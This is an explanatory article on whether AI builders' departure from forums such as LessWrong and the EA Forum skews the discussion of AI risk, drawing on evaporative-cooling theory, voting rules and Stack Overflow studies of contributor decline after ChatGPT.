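# How the Departure of AI Builders from Debate Forums Shapes the Discussion of AI Risk

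## What is the claim that builders leave the debate?

Since the late 2000s, much of the public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence has taken place on a few online forums, mainly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Some members build AI systems for a living, but many do not. For more than a decade, members have suspected that the people who build things gradually leave the debate. If they are right, readers of the forums see a narrower range of opinion about AI than informed people hold.

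In these debates, "AI risk" mainly means the possibility that AI systems much more capable than people will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will then be unable to correct them or switch them off. Researchers call the work of preventing this "alignment". The worst outcomes are human extinction and the permanent loss of human control over the future, which forum members group under "existential risk". The interviewer in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), who questioned AI safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, started from this framing, asking how people had prevented "the catastrophe" in an imagined future and which research would reduce existential risk the most. Forum members also discuss biased hiring software, job losses and deepfakes, but they seldom mean these when they say "AI risk".

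### The comment about people who get things done

A LessWrong thread, listed in the site's archive under 16 June 2015, contains a compact statement of the suspicion. The user diegocaleiro had complained, in *Effectively Less Altruistically Wrong Codex*, that the site was losing its place as its community's central meeting point and that nobody was acting on the problem. (LessWrong was then in a slump and recovered after a relaunch in 2017.) The post ended with a score of minus five.

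One commenter answered that more discussion was not the goal. The commenter wrote that people who want to get things done gradually stop posting because posting achieves so little. Those who cared about AI risk started MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. Those who cared about habits of mind started CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning in workshops, and those who cared about altruism started GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The commenter thought a forum was useful for bringing such people together, but that its members "should HOPE they leave", since leaving means they have found something more valuable to do. The commenter added that the people who stay are mostly not doers and that new doers notice this and go elsewhere, which would mean each departure makes the next one more likely.

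Another member defended the forum, saying that writing lets people set out complex arguments and examine the sources. The defender added that a forum uses time people spend on breaks from their regular work, gathers more varied perspectives than a single organisation contains, and brings the conclusions to a larger audience, some of whom may join in. The first commenter granted part of this but thought that reading a book, meditating or exercising would still be a better use of the time. The defender questioned whether it was good that doers leave, but never disputed that they do.

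Anna Salamon co-founded CFAR, which makes her a doer in the commenter's sense, but she took the opposite view of what doers should want. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, published in November 2016, she argued that progress on problems such as AI safety needs one shared conversation, in which people have read the same posts, build on earlier arguments and have to respond when someone points out an error. She thought that good writing was still appearing in many places, but that nobody could assume anyone else had read it.

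Two of the commenter's three examples could not have grown out of people tiring of LessWrong, because they are older than the site. LessWrong opened in March 2009. GiveWell dates from 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had co-founded MIRI under an earlier name in 2000. Only CFAR, which began in 2012, fits that account. None of the three trained large AI models, and OpenAI did not exist until December 2015. The comment was about doers in general, and applying it to the staff of today's AI companies is a stretch, since its writer probably did not have them in mind.

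### Four claims in one

Applied to AI builders, the comment runs together four claims, and each could be true while another is false:

- Builders take part in the forums less than other people who follow AI risk.
- Builders take part less than they once did.
- Builders hold different views about AI risk from the people who stay.
- The absence of builders changes which views dominate.

Low participation means little without a comparison group. Employees of AI companies are a small share of the people interested in AI risk, so a forum with few of them may have about as many as expected. Some have taken part. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* on the EA Forum, Richard Ngo used his own name and disclosed that he worked at OpenAI when he argued about whether to pause AI development.

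The evidence of decline is usually a list of names. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, sunwillrise (2024) listed around ten well-known LessWrong writers who had left or slowed down, including Ngo. Ben Pace, one of the site's administrators, replied that most people do not keep up a blog for ten years anyway. Such a list therefore supports the claim only if builders left or slowed down faster than other members. sunwillrise's list cannot show this, partly because several people on it do not build AI. One of them, the essayist Gwern Branwen, replied in the same thread that he had moved to his own website because he could design its pages as he liked and because he got less out of arguing than he used to. He also thought that departures were the wrong thing to count, because a writer ought to outgrow a forum over ten years, and that the more worrying sign was how few new writers were emerging.

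Whether leavers think differently from stayers depends largely on why they left. In *The Craft & The Community*, a LessWrong member recalled several dissenters who had wanted the site to produce more practical results. By this account, most eventually moved on, either because they got busy or because they were frustrated at making no progress. People of any opinion can get busy, but frustration removes those who disagree. Such departures drive evaporative cooling, in which the members least attached to a group's view leave first and the rest hold it more strongly. The member who posted *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* left out of disagreement, objecting to concerns about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) that they thought rested on flawed reasoning. A single farewell cannot show how many builders left for reasons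 like that and how many were merely busy.

The claim about dominance needs the most evidence. If builders differ from the remaining members but were always few, they could all leave and the average opinion would hardly change. Counting the builders who left can also understate the loss, because one builder with first-hand knowledge of how a model behaves may change a discussion with a single comment. And if builders with distinctive views never joined, the forums' range of opinion would have been narrow from the start, and there would be no decline to measure.

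### Which builders, and what kind of absence

A builder here is someone whose main work is making AI systems. The term covers groups with different relations to the forums. Capabilities staff at companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work on making the models more able. Safety staff at the same companies study how to keep the models under control, which is also the forums' subject. Founders, the people the 2015 commenter had in mind, set up organisations. A finding about one group does not carry over to another. If safety staff posted often and capabilities staff hardly at all, a count of "AI company employees" would be high even though readers were hearing almost entirely from safety staff.

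Absence needs the same care, because a forum's records show some kinds of it and hide others.

| Kind of absence | What the forum's records show | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | Nothing | Views that were never there |
| Left | A posting history that stops | Views that used to be there |
| Silent but reading | Either no posts or a history that stops | The person's arguments, though perhaps not the person's votes |
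| Relocated | A posting history that stops or thins out | The arguments in this venue, though others may link to them |

In *Effectively Less Altruistically Wrong Codex*, the thread where the 2015 comment appeared, another participant offered a rival explanation for the exodus, that people had split up across separate sites. Effective altruists had their own forum, people who wrote about rationality had gone to blogs and Facebook, and MIRI's AI risk researchers had their own forum. A commenter in *LessWrong, Effective Altruism Forum and Slate Star*, a thread from the week before, had also named internet chat channels, the comment section of the blog Slate Star Codex and possibly Tumblr. These people kept talking rather than giving up talk for action, but they did so in places where a LessWrong reader might not look and where the two sides of an argument might never answer each other.

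Researchers cannot tell from the posting record whether someone has left the site for good or still reads it every day. To find out, they have to ask people directly or have access to its private data on reading and voting.

### The forums and their voting rules

LessWrong describes itself as a community for improving reasoning and decision-making, though much of its discussion is now about AI. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry, the team that runs the site became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and had received just over $5 million from three grantmakers by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than $2.3 million, the Future Fund $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. Anyone can open an account and post. Each week, moderators choose a few posts to feature and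 email to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025.

The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 and also runs, is much harder to join. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum's guide for newcomers from around 2021, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, described as researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and similar institutions, together with their collaborators. Members can post without review and promote other people's writing from LessWrong. Safety staff at AI companies were thus among the people with the most direct access. But professional alignment researchers do not qualify automatically, because existing members must first be enthusiastic about their work. In a reply under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator confirmed that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers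 to send out invitations in rounds. A builder who does not post there may never have been invited, but can still submit work for review or post it on LessWrong, where all Alignment Forum posts also appear.

The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members rank AI risk among the most important problems. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry, the site launched in 2014, was rebuilt in 2018, and is supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The forum's user guide allows new accounts to post, comment and vote, but newcomers do face some limits. In *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies*, Cheng announced for the moderators that the site was adopting LessWrong's automatic rate limits, which mostly slow down users with low scores.

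Those scores, known as karma, come from other users' votes on what a person has written. Votes affect how long a post stays on the front page and how high a comment appears beneath it, so they determine much of what a casual visitor sees. Votes count for more when the voter has more karma. On the scale that jimrandomh and other LessWrong members have set out, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, cast by holding the button down, counts for one point from a new account, six from a user with 1,000 karma, ten at 25,000 and sixteen at 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives an identical scale. In the discussion under LessWrong's *Vote strength*, one user recalled that part of the purpose was to keep waves of new members from overwhelming the site and its culture.

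Builders who read without writing earn no karma, so their strongest vote stays at one point, while a regular with 25,000 karma can give a post ten. The advantage grows slowly, though. A user with 100,000 karma has a strong vote worth thirteen points, compared with six for a user with 1,000, and sixteen newcomers can match the most powerful member on the site. Both LessWrong and the EA Forum also let users vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from how good they think it is. On the EA Forum only the quality vote affects the writer's karma, so a builder with unpopular opinions can still build up a good score, provided that readers who disagree don't also vote down the quality of the comments.

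## What happens to a group's opinions when some members leave?

The average opinion on a forum can change even if no member changes their mind. In an imaginary forum of 100 members, 60 estimate a 20% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe and 40 estimate a 60% chance, so the mean is 36%. If 30 members of the less worried group leave, the mean rises to about 43%. If 30 newcomers who estimate a 60% chance then join, it rises to 48%.

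| Stage | Members at 20% | Members at 60% | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 36% |
| After 30 leave | 30 | 40 | about 43% |
| After 30 join | 30 | 70 | 48% |

The forum ends up as large as it began, but its mean estimate is 12 points higher. Nobody has changed their mind, though a visitor who saw only the two averages might think the worried members had won the argument. The increase is a composition effect, a change in a group's average that comes entirely from who joins and who leaves.

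### Exit, persuasion and entry

Real forums change in both ways at once, so it helps to separate them. Let M0 be the mean of all members at the start and M1 the mean of all members at the end. Some people are members on both dates. Let S0 be the mean of these stayers at the start and S1 their mean at the end. Then

M1 − M0 = (S0 − M0) + (S1 − S0) + (M1 − S1)

because S0 and S1 cancel out on the right-hand side. S0 − M0 is the effect of exit: it compares the stayers with the whole membership on the same day, before anyone has had time to think again. S1 − S0 is persuasion among the stayers, which here covers anything that changes their minds, including news. M1 − S1 is the effect of entry. In the example, exit adds 6.9 points, persuasion adds nothing and entry adds 5.1.

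The exit part also equals the share of members who leave multiplied by the gap between the stayers' mean and the leavers' mean. In the example, that is 0.3 × (42.9 − 20), or 6.9 points. If 5% of members leave and their mean estimate is 40 points below the stayers', the group's mean rises by only 2 points.

Exit does not change a group's average opinion when leavers and stayers have the same mean. This happens if the leavers are a fair sample of the membership. Had 18 of the 60 and 12 of the 40 left, the mean would still be 36%. It also happens if both extremes leave in balance. Suppose that 25 members put the risk at 10%, 50 at 40% and 25 at 70%, and that 20 people leave from each end. The mean stays at 40%, but the share of members with an extreme estimate falls from half to a sixth. Readers now see a much narrower range of opinion, which the average does not show.

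Readers also see a group's opinions through its posts, so frequent posters count for more. If each of the 30 leavers in the first example had posted five times as often as anyone else, the average estimate weighted by posts would have been about 27% before they left and 43% after. That is a rise of 16 points, compared with 7 for the mean across members.

Dividing a change in a group's opinions into departures and persuasion does not identify its causes. If the remaining members change their minds because the people who used to argue with them have left, the change counts as persuasion even though departures caused it. Opinions can also become more extreme without any departures. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart, 2026) simulates 100 people who never leave. Each moves towards those who seem similar and away from those who seem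 different. Depending on the settings, they reach a consensus, form two camps within the accepted range of opinion, or form two camps that drift far outside it. So a forum whose members grow more extreme has not necessarily lost its moderates.

### Yudkowsky's version: the doubters leave first

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the members who leave a group after a shock tend to be the doubters. He started from the puzzling finding that cults sometimes believe more strongly after a prophecy fails. The Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975, and the Unarians, who expected a fleet of alien spaceships on 27 September of that year, both survived their failed predictions.

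The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with the facts or with their own conduct. Someone who has given away all their property because flying saucers are coming finds it very hard to admit the mistake, so they look for reasons to keep believing and end up more fanatical than before. On this account, the group becomes more fanatical because each member does, so the change is all persuasion, in the terms above.

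Yudkowsky's alternative came from physics. Experimenters can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it behind an energy barrier slightly too high for the average atom to cross. Occasionally an atom moves fast enough to escape, and because it carries more energy than average, the average energy of the remaining atoms falls.

Yudkowsky thought that groups could work in a similar way. When a prophecy fails or a scandal breaks, the members who already had doubts are the most likely to leave. Until then, they had restrained the zealots by arguing with them. Once they are gone, the discussion is between extreme believers and slightly less extreme ones, and the group's consensus settles somewhere between the two. In this part of his account, the group changes only because members leave. Yudkowsky added that the remaining members then encourage one another, suppress dissent and may each become more fanatical.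 His account therefore includes persuasion too, and the two explanations differ mainly over how opinions start to harden. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what the remaining members believed before the shock.

A group's opinions could also become more extreme before members leave. In its review of earlier work, *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (de Kock, 2024) describes a theory that discussion among like-minded people makes their positions more extreme, which then drives moderates out.

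Yudkowsky supported his argument with three cases. One was a flying saucer group from 1954, made famous by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). One member left the house as soon as the saucer failed to land, and Yudkowsky asked whether that was likely to have been an average member or a relatively sceptical one. Another case was the Objectivists, the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. When they learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many left with Branden for a looser form of the philosophy. Those who stayed with Rand were her firmest believers, and perhaps some undecided members who from then on heard only one side. A commenter, Adirian, argued instead that the split had produced two groups with different definitions of Objectivism, neither of them fanatical.

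The last case was a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities. A small faction of social democrats kept insulting the libertarians on the list. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. This is the closest of the three cases to an AI risk forum, since no prophecy had failed and members left because others had made the list unpleasant. The account is only Yudkowsky's recollection, with no counts to support it.

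Yudkowsky concluded that groups should be slow to expel dissenters, since each expulsion makes someone else the new outlier. But he also saw some merit in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its practitioners stop writing for outsiders, and he agreed that a technical mailing list may have to exclude people who lack the background. Whether a departure harms the discussion depends partly on what the person who left knew.

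### What the failed prophecies show

Archival evidence contradicts the published account of the flying saucer group. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the group had recruited eagerly before the prophecy failed and dissolved afterwards. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, told a magazine in 1955 that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up. The researchers also interfered. One of them, Riecken, posed as a believer and gained a high spiritual rank. On the night the prophecy failed, Martin wrote her message explaining the failure only after he had come back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone. If the group's beliefs never hardened, the case is not evidence for either dissonance or evaporative cooling.

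Yudkowsky's opening example is also doubtful. Kelly cites two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses, published in 1970 and 1989, which both found that members recruited less after prophecies failed. However, a group could recruit less even as its core members became more convinced.

Researchers disagree about how groups usually fare. In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton held that such crises tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly went back to five groups that Melton had counted as survivors and reports that two fell apart at once, a third lost many of its members, and the fate of a fourth cannot be verified. In an earlier article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), Kelly argued that the most common outcome is the end of the group, and that scholars had missed this because surviving groups are easier to find and study. The same bias would make the evidence for evaporative cooling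 look stronger than it is, because a group that loses its doubters and then everyone else leaves no hardened believers to write about.

The most detailed evidence on who leaves comes from a small Baha'i sect in Montana, whose leaders set twenty dates between 1980 and 1995 for Armageddon or for lesser disasters leading up to it. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, observed the group in four studies and interviewed current and former members. Nobody defected until six months after the first failure, and those who left usually cited doctrinal disputes or personal conflicts, not the prophecy. The members who stayed did not become more fervent. Those who had been through the failures of the 1980s took the later predictions least seriously, and by 1996 the researchers could find only one member who still cared much about the dates. The researchers spoke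 to only about nine former members, who may not have given all their reasons for leaving. Still, the remaining members' views changed in the opposite direction from what Yudkowsky expected, and counting departures alone would not have revealed this.

### Zhang's version: the best contributors leave first

Xianhang Zhang, a writer on the design of social software, borrowed Yudkowsky's phrase in *Social Software Sundays #2* (2010), but in his account the most valuable contributors leave, because they get the least out of staying. If anyone can join a community, the people most eager to join are those below its average quality, since they have the most to gain from the other members. Their arrival lowers the standard, and the best members leave because they no longer get what they came for. This lowers the standard again, which disappoints the next best members. Zhang thought the process could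 continue until the only people left were too unskilled to notice how mediocre the group had become.

His main example was the technology business in Silicon Valley. Newcomers go to public parties and networking events, while the serious work happens at private gatherings that many of them never hear about. Anyone reasonably able soon gets invited to more exclusive events and stops attending the open ones.

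Zhang also described ways to slow the process. A community can choose its members, or rely on what he called social gating, where some feature of the place puts off people with little interest in the subject. He credited the long survival of BayCHI, a local group that holds talks on design, to topics so unglamorous that only interested people would give up three hours for them. An organiser can also offer valuable people a special role. One conference attracted the design directors of Facebook and Google by putting them on a panel. A site can also divide itself into small spaces, so that a bad contributor in one does not spoil the others.

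Ribbonfarm's *Warrens, Plazas and the Edge of Legibility* (2010) summarized Zhang's idea as the departure of the highest-status members. But status and quality can differ, since an expert who has never posted has no karma.

The leavers Yudkowsky describes have different opinions from the stayers, so their departure moves the group's average. Zhang's leavers are better contributors than the stayers, so the quality of what the group produces falls when they go, but its opinions may not necessarily change. If the best 30 writers on the imaginary forum were 18 of the less worried members and 12 of the more worried ones, they could all leave and the mean would remain 36%, though the arguments on both sides would get worse. The two processes coincide only when the most skilled members are also the least convinced of the risk, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about builders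 leaving. To check whether that is the case, a researcher would need to know what each leaver thought about AI risk and how good their contributions were.

### Complaint, fit and silence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go, and they would also have complained most effectively. In his starting example, the Nigerian railway's most demanding customers switched to road transport, so its managers no longer heard from the people who might have forced them to improve. Loyalty can delay exit long enough for complaints to work.

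The main challenge to this view came from East Germany in 1989, where leaving and complaining increased together. People fled in large numbers through Hungary, and their flight encouraged those at home to demonstrate. Hirschman revisited his theory in a 1993 article and accepted that exit and voice can reinforce each other. Departures from a forum might likewise prompt the remaining members to ask what went wrong.

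In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider also considered the people who join. He argued that organisations grow more uniform through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. They attract people who resemble the existing staff, hire those who seem to fit, and lose those who turn out not to. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, call the last step the "attrition of misfits". Selection is weak on an open forum, but newcomers still decide whether they feel at home. AURA Lab's *Attraction Selection Attrition Framework* extends the cycle to online communities, where members who feel out of place can leave quietly.

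Researchers have found it easier to show that members of an organisation are alike than to show why. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, came closer to testing the effect of departures by showing that personalities varied less among employees with longer service. But both results could also occur if colleagues become more alike after they are hired. *Do People Make the Place?* tested whether organisations attract different kinds of people by giving participants job offers from two organisations and asking them to accept one. Of the needs measured, the two sets of recruits differed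 only in their need for achievement. All of these studies concern personality, which is harder to change than an opinion about AI.

Members can also fall silent without leaving. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, proposed in *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) that people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining ground and speak up less when they think they are in the minority. Their view then looks rarer than it is, which discourages others who share it. If 20 of the 60 less worried members stopped posting, the mean across all members would still be 36%, but the mean among those still posting would be 40%.

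People seem to be slightly more willing to voice an opinion when they think others share it. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled the available surveys in *Perceived Support for One's Opinions and Willingness to Speak Out* (1997) and found only a very small correlation between perceived support and willingness to speak. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski pooled many more studies in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) and found a correlation of about 0.1, which means that differences in perceived support account for roughly 1% of the variation in willingness to speak. The effect could still add up if each person's silence made the next person's more likely, but a correlation measured at a single moment cannot show whether this happens.

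### How one departure can lead to the next

*Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how far such a chain can go. The model places all possible content on a line, such as political left to right. Each person posts from one point on the line and enjoys reading anything within a certain interval around it. People in the model never change their minds and only decide whether to take part, so every change in the community is a composition effect.

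A person gains one unit from each post they like and loses b units from each post they dislike. On a forum that shows everybody the same posts, the person stays if the share they like, f, satisfies f ≥ b(1 − f), which means f must be at least b/(1 + b). This minimum is the person's participation threshold. It is one half when b is 1 and three quarters when b is 3. Dwork and colleagues suggest that people who come looking for debate have low thresholds, because they will tolerate a lot that they dislike. A person's threshold also falls when a site filters out some of what they dislike.

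Each departure changes the mix of posts for everyone else, which can lead more members to leave. In the earlier example, a forum has 60 members at 20% and 40 at 60%. Suppose everyone posts equally often, the more worried members are happy to read anything, and each of the less worried members wants at least half of what others post to come from their own side. At first, each less worried member gets 59 posts in 99 from their own side. If 19 of them left for new jobs, the remaining 41 would still get exactly half. If a twentieth leaves, the other 40 get 39 posts in 79, just under half. One of them then leaves, which lowers the share further for the rest, and soon all of them have left. The mean, which was 36% with all 100 members, is then 60%. If the threshold were 40% instead of half, 30 of the less worried members could leave and the other 30 would stay.

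Dwork and colleagues prove that a few people can keep an unmoderated site from holding more than a handful of users, however many would otherwise have been happy there. This can happen when those few post things that everyone else finds intolerable and are the first to arrive. Excluding them can therefore increase both the number of users and the range of views on the site.

Exclusion can also backfire. In one of the paper's examples, a large site bans a small group at one end of the line to keep everybody else. The banned users start a rival site. Their nearest neighbours on the line like everything there and follow them, and then the next group does too. The original site ends up with a tiny fraction of the population.

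These proofs and constructed examples show what can happen, not how often it does. The result about the intolerable few depends on the order in which people arrive, and real people disagree along more than one dimension. Still, the model shows that an observer may learn little about why later members left from the reasons for the first departures. If twenty people left for work, forty more could then leave because they felt outnumbered. Field studies of other online communities give some idea of whether this happens in practice.

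### The 2022 dispute in effective altruism

In December 2022, effective altruists argued about members leaving their movement. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed the month before, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Members were also arguing about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference centre. In the EA Forum post *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*, freedomandutility (2022) warned that the least committed members would leave and that the rest would be worse at spotting the movement's mistakes. freedomandutility proposed that organisers aim to produce moderately engaged members rather than highly engaged ones, because they might offer more useful criticism.

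A user called lastmistborn liked the proposal but expected different people to leave. Some members cared a great deal about openness and accountability and felt that the movement's main organisations had neglected both. Others cared about evidence and could not reconcile that with buying the manor house. A third group thought effective altruists did not act on their own principles. A fourth feared for their careers, and a fifth simply did not want the bad publicity. lastmistborn thought only the fifth group clearly fitted the evaporative cooling story, and that the first two, and to a lesser extent the next two, were likely to be strong believers who would leave because of their beliefs.

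The disagreement depends on whether members are attached to the principles of effective altruism or to the organisations that promote them. Someone can be devoted to the principles and have lost all trust in the organisations. If such people leave, the remaining members are more loyal to the organisations and, on average, less committed to the principles. Those who leave resemble Hirschman's demanding customers, who are the first to go. Another member, Chris Leong, replied that the forum had seen almost non-stop criticism since the collapse, and freedomandutility agreed but expected it to dry up within a few months. A user called Arepo objected that the criticism had not visibly changed how the main organisations behaved. Members were using what Hirschman called voice, but without effect, which gave them a good reason to leave.

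Both sides in the thread were guessing, because nobody had counted who was leaving. To settle the matter, someone would have had to measure members' commitment to the principles and their trust in the organisations separately, before the collapse, and then record who stopped taking part. The same two kinds of attachment exist on an AI risk forum. A builder may think the risk is as high as the other members do, or higher, and still leave because of how those members argue about it. Such departures would leave the forum's mean estimate of the risk unchanged or lower it.

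## What happened when skilled members left other online communities?

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has lost most of its activity in a few years. Programmers posted 108,563 new questions there in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). By December 2025 the monthly total had fallen to 3,607, according to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*.

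The site's posting records are public, and members earn reputation points for answers that others find useful, much as forum members earn karma. Researchers can therefore compare what experts and beginners did during the decline, but they disagree about which group reduced its activity more.

### Did the experts leave?

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland's business school argues in his working paper *When Effort Stops Signalling* that generative AI is driving experts away. He analysed 24,304 contributors over 17 months, InfrastructureNews reported in *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (July 2026). Less established members tended to leave first, but after 2022 members with high reputations left at an increasing rate. Departures among less established members did not speed up in the same way, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

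Ching calls his explanation signal compression. When anyone can use a chatbot to produce an answer that looks expert, real expertise stops standing out, and the people who put the most effort into acquiring it have the least reason to keep showing it.

The press overstated this. TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* described the best contributors as "leaving in droves" and omitted that less established members left first. A departure rate can rise fast and still be low. Suppose 10% of beginners and 2% of experts leave each month, and a year later the rates are 10% and 6%. The experts' rate has tripled, but beginners are still more likely to leave.

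Posting records also show when people stop posting, but not why. Experts may have posted less simply because there were fewer questions to answer each month. Some were also in conflict with the company that runs the site. The site's moderators and contributors went on strike in 2023, and the title of a study of the strike, *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), suggests that their grievances went beyond AI.

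An earlier study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), found no sign that experts withdrew more than other users. It compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to the end of May 2023 with those on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese users, who could not officially use ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled poorly. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% towards the end of that period.

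The researchers then sorted posts by how many times the author had posted before. This comparison leaves out the Chinese site, for which they had no data on experience. Converted from the logarithms in which they report them, their estimates are:

| Author's previous posts | Fall in posts relative to the comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | about 8% |
| 1 to 10 | about 22% |
| 11 to 100 | about 22% |
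| More than 100 | about 15% |

People with some experience cut back on posting more than first-time posters or the most prolific members did. If ChatGPT also reduced posting on the comparison sites, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think likely, the true declines were larger than the estimates. The comparison sites help rule out causes that affected all such sites at once, but they don't rule out a quarrel specific to Stack Overflow.

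A third study points the other way again. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used data from October 2021 to March 2023 and found a similar overall decline. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that the decline was concentrated among newer users with few social ties on the site, while experienced contributors stayed active. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues noticed the contradiction and left it for others to resolve.

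### How the findings could fit together

Ching counted departures, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted posts. An expert who goes from twenty answers a month to fifteen has cut their output by a quarter without leaving. If experts usually cut back before they quit, their posts would fall in the first six months and departures would rise later, after the earlier study's data ended.

How quickly members can be replaced may matter too. Another beginner can replace one who leaves the next day, keeping the number of posts by beginners the same, but replacing someone who has written hundreds of good answers takes years. The two studies also define experts differently. A person who has asked 101 questions and answered none is an expert by number of posts, but might have a modest reputation.

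*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that experts cut back without leaving. The study covers the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Among members who posted at least ten times in the first year, habitual answerers were those whose posts that year were at least 80% answers, and habitual askers were those whose posts were at least 80% questions. Habitual answerers made up only 2.2% of users.

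A year before ChatGPT came out, habitual answerers averaged about 3.8 answers a week. Their average dropped by about 0.2 as soon as it was released, then kept falling. These averages seem to cover only people who posted in a given week. Habitual askers, who ask at least four questions for every answer, averaged 1.6 questions and 1.1 answers, which would be impossible if the averages included everyone. If so, anyone who quit drops out of the average, and the decline comes from experts who were still answering.

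The habitual askers show how such an average can mislead. Their answers per person rose after ChatGPT, and Kim and colleagues describe them as having shifted from asking to answering. But the number who answered at least one question fell from 7,308 in the year before to 3,413 in the year after. The 2,802 who answered in both years hardly changed, averaging 2.77 answers each before and 2.75 after. Much of the rise came from a change in who was answering, as 4,506 people who had answered only occasionally stopped and 611 others, who were more active, started.

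Kim and colleagues had no comparison site and measured each group against its own earlier trend. They also chose both groups from people who were active in the first year, and some people active in one year will leave in the next, whether or not a chatbot is available.

One of their results fits poorly with Ching's explanation. If chatbots had made expert and beginner answers hard to tell apart, people asking questions should have stopped favouring the experts. Instead, when ChatGPT came out, the share of answers that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points for habitual answerers and fell by two points for habitual askers. Readers could apparently still recognise expertise. Experts may still have felt less valued, since acceptance reflects one asker's judgement and is a poor measure of how many people read the answer.

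Taken together, the studies make it likely that experts on Stack Overflow posted less soon after ChatGPT arrived and that more of them left over time. They do not support the stronger claim that experts left before everyone else. Settling that question would require following the same people for several years and recording how much they posted and when they stopped.

### Harder questions on a smaller site

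The questions that remained on Stack Overflow got harder, although Zhang's account of evaporative cooling, in which the best contributors leave first, implies that quality should fall. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model grade 54,600 questions about Python programming from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it. Advanced questions rose from 15% of the total to 53.8%, while basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. The code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the AI model's grading.

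Quality also held up by other measures. Simon Business School's *Jinyang Zheng co-authors paper in Information Systems Research* describes research in which the remaining questions were more complex and better on average. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found little change in the votes that posts received in the first six months.

Although advanced questions made up a larger share of the total, their number fell from roughly 16,000 in November 2022 to about 1,900 in December 2025, if Han and colleagues' percentages held for the whole site. Readers who came for difficult material would have found the average question more interesting but had almost 90% fewer difficult ones to read.

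The average quality of questions on Stack Overflow rose because beginners found chatbots a better place to take easy ones. A community's quality thus depends on which members get a good alternative. If chatbots had been useful only to experts, their departure could have left the site full of basic questions. An AI risk forum could improve or decline, because newcomers can ask a chatbot to explain the standard arguments and builders can discuss their work with well-informed colleagues.

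### What happens when a contributor gets a job

The 2015 commenter on LessWrong thought that people stop posting once they have found something more valuable to do. *What Makes Geeks Tick?* offers a rough test by comparing Stack Overflow members' activity before and after they started new jobs. Afterwards, members did 23.7% less of the activity that can raise their reputation and 7.4% less of the activity that cannot.

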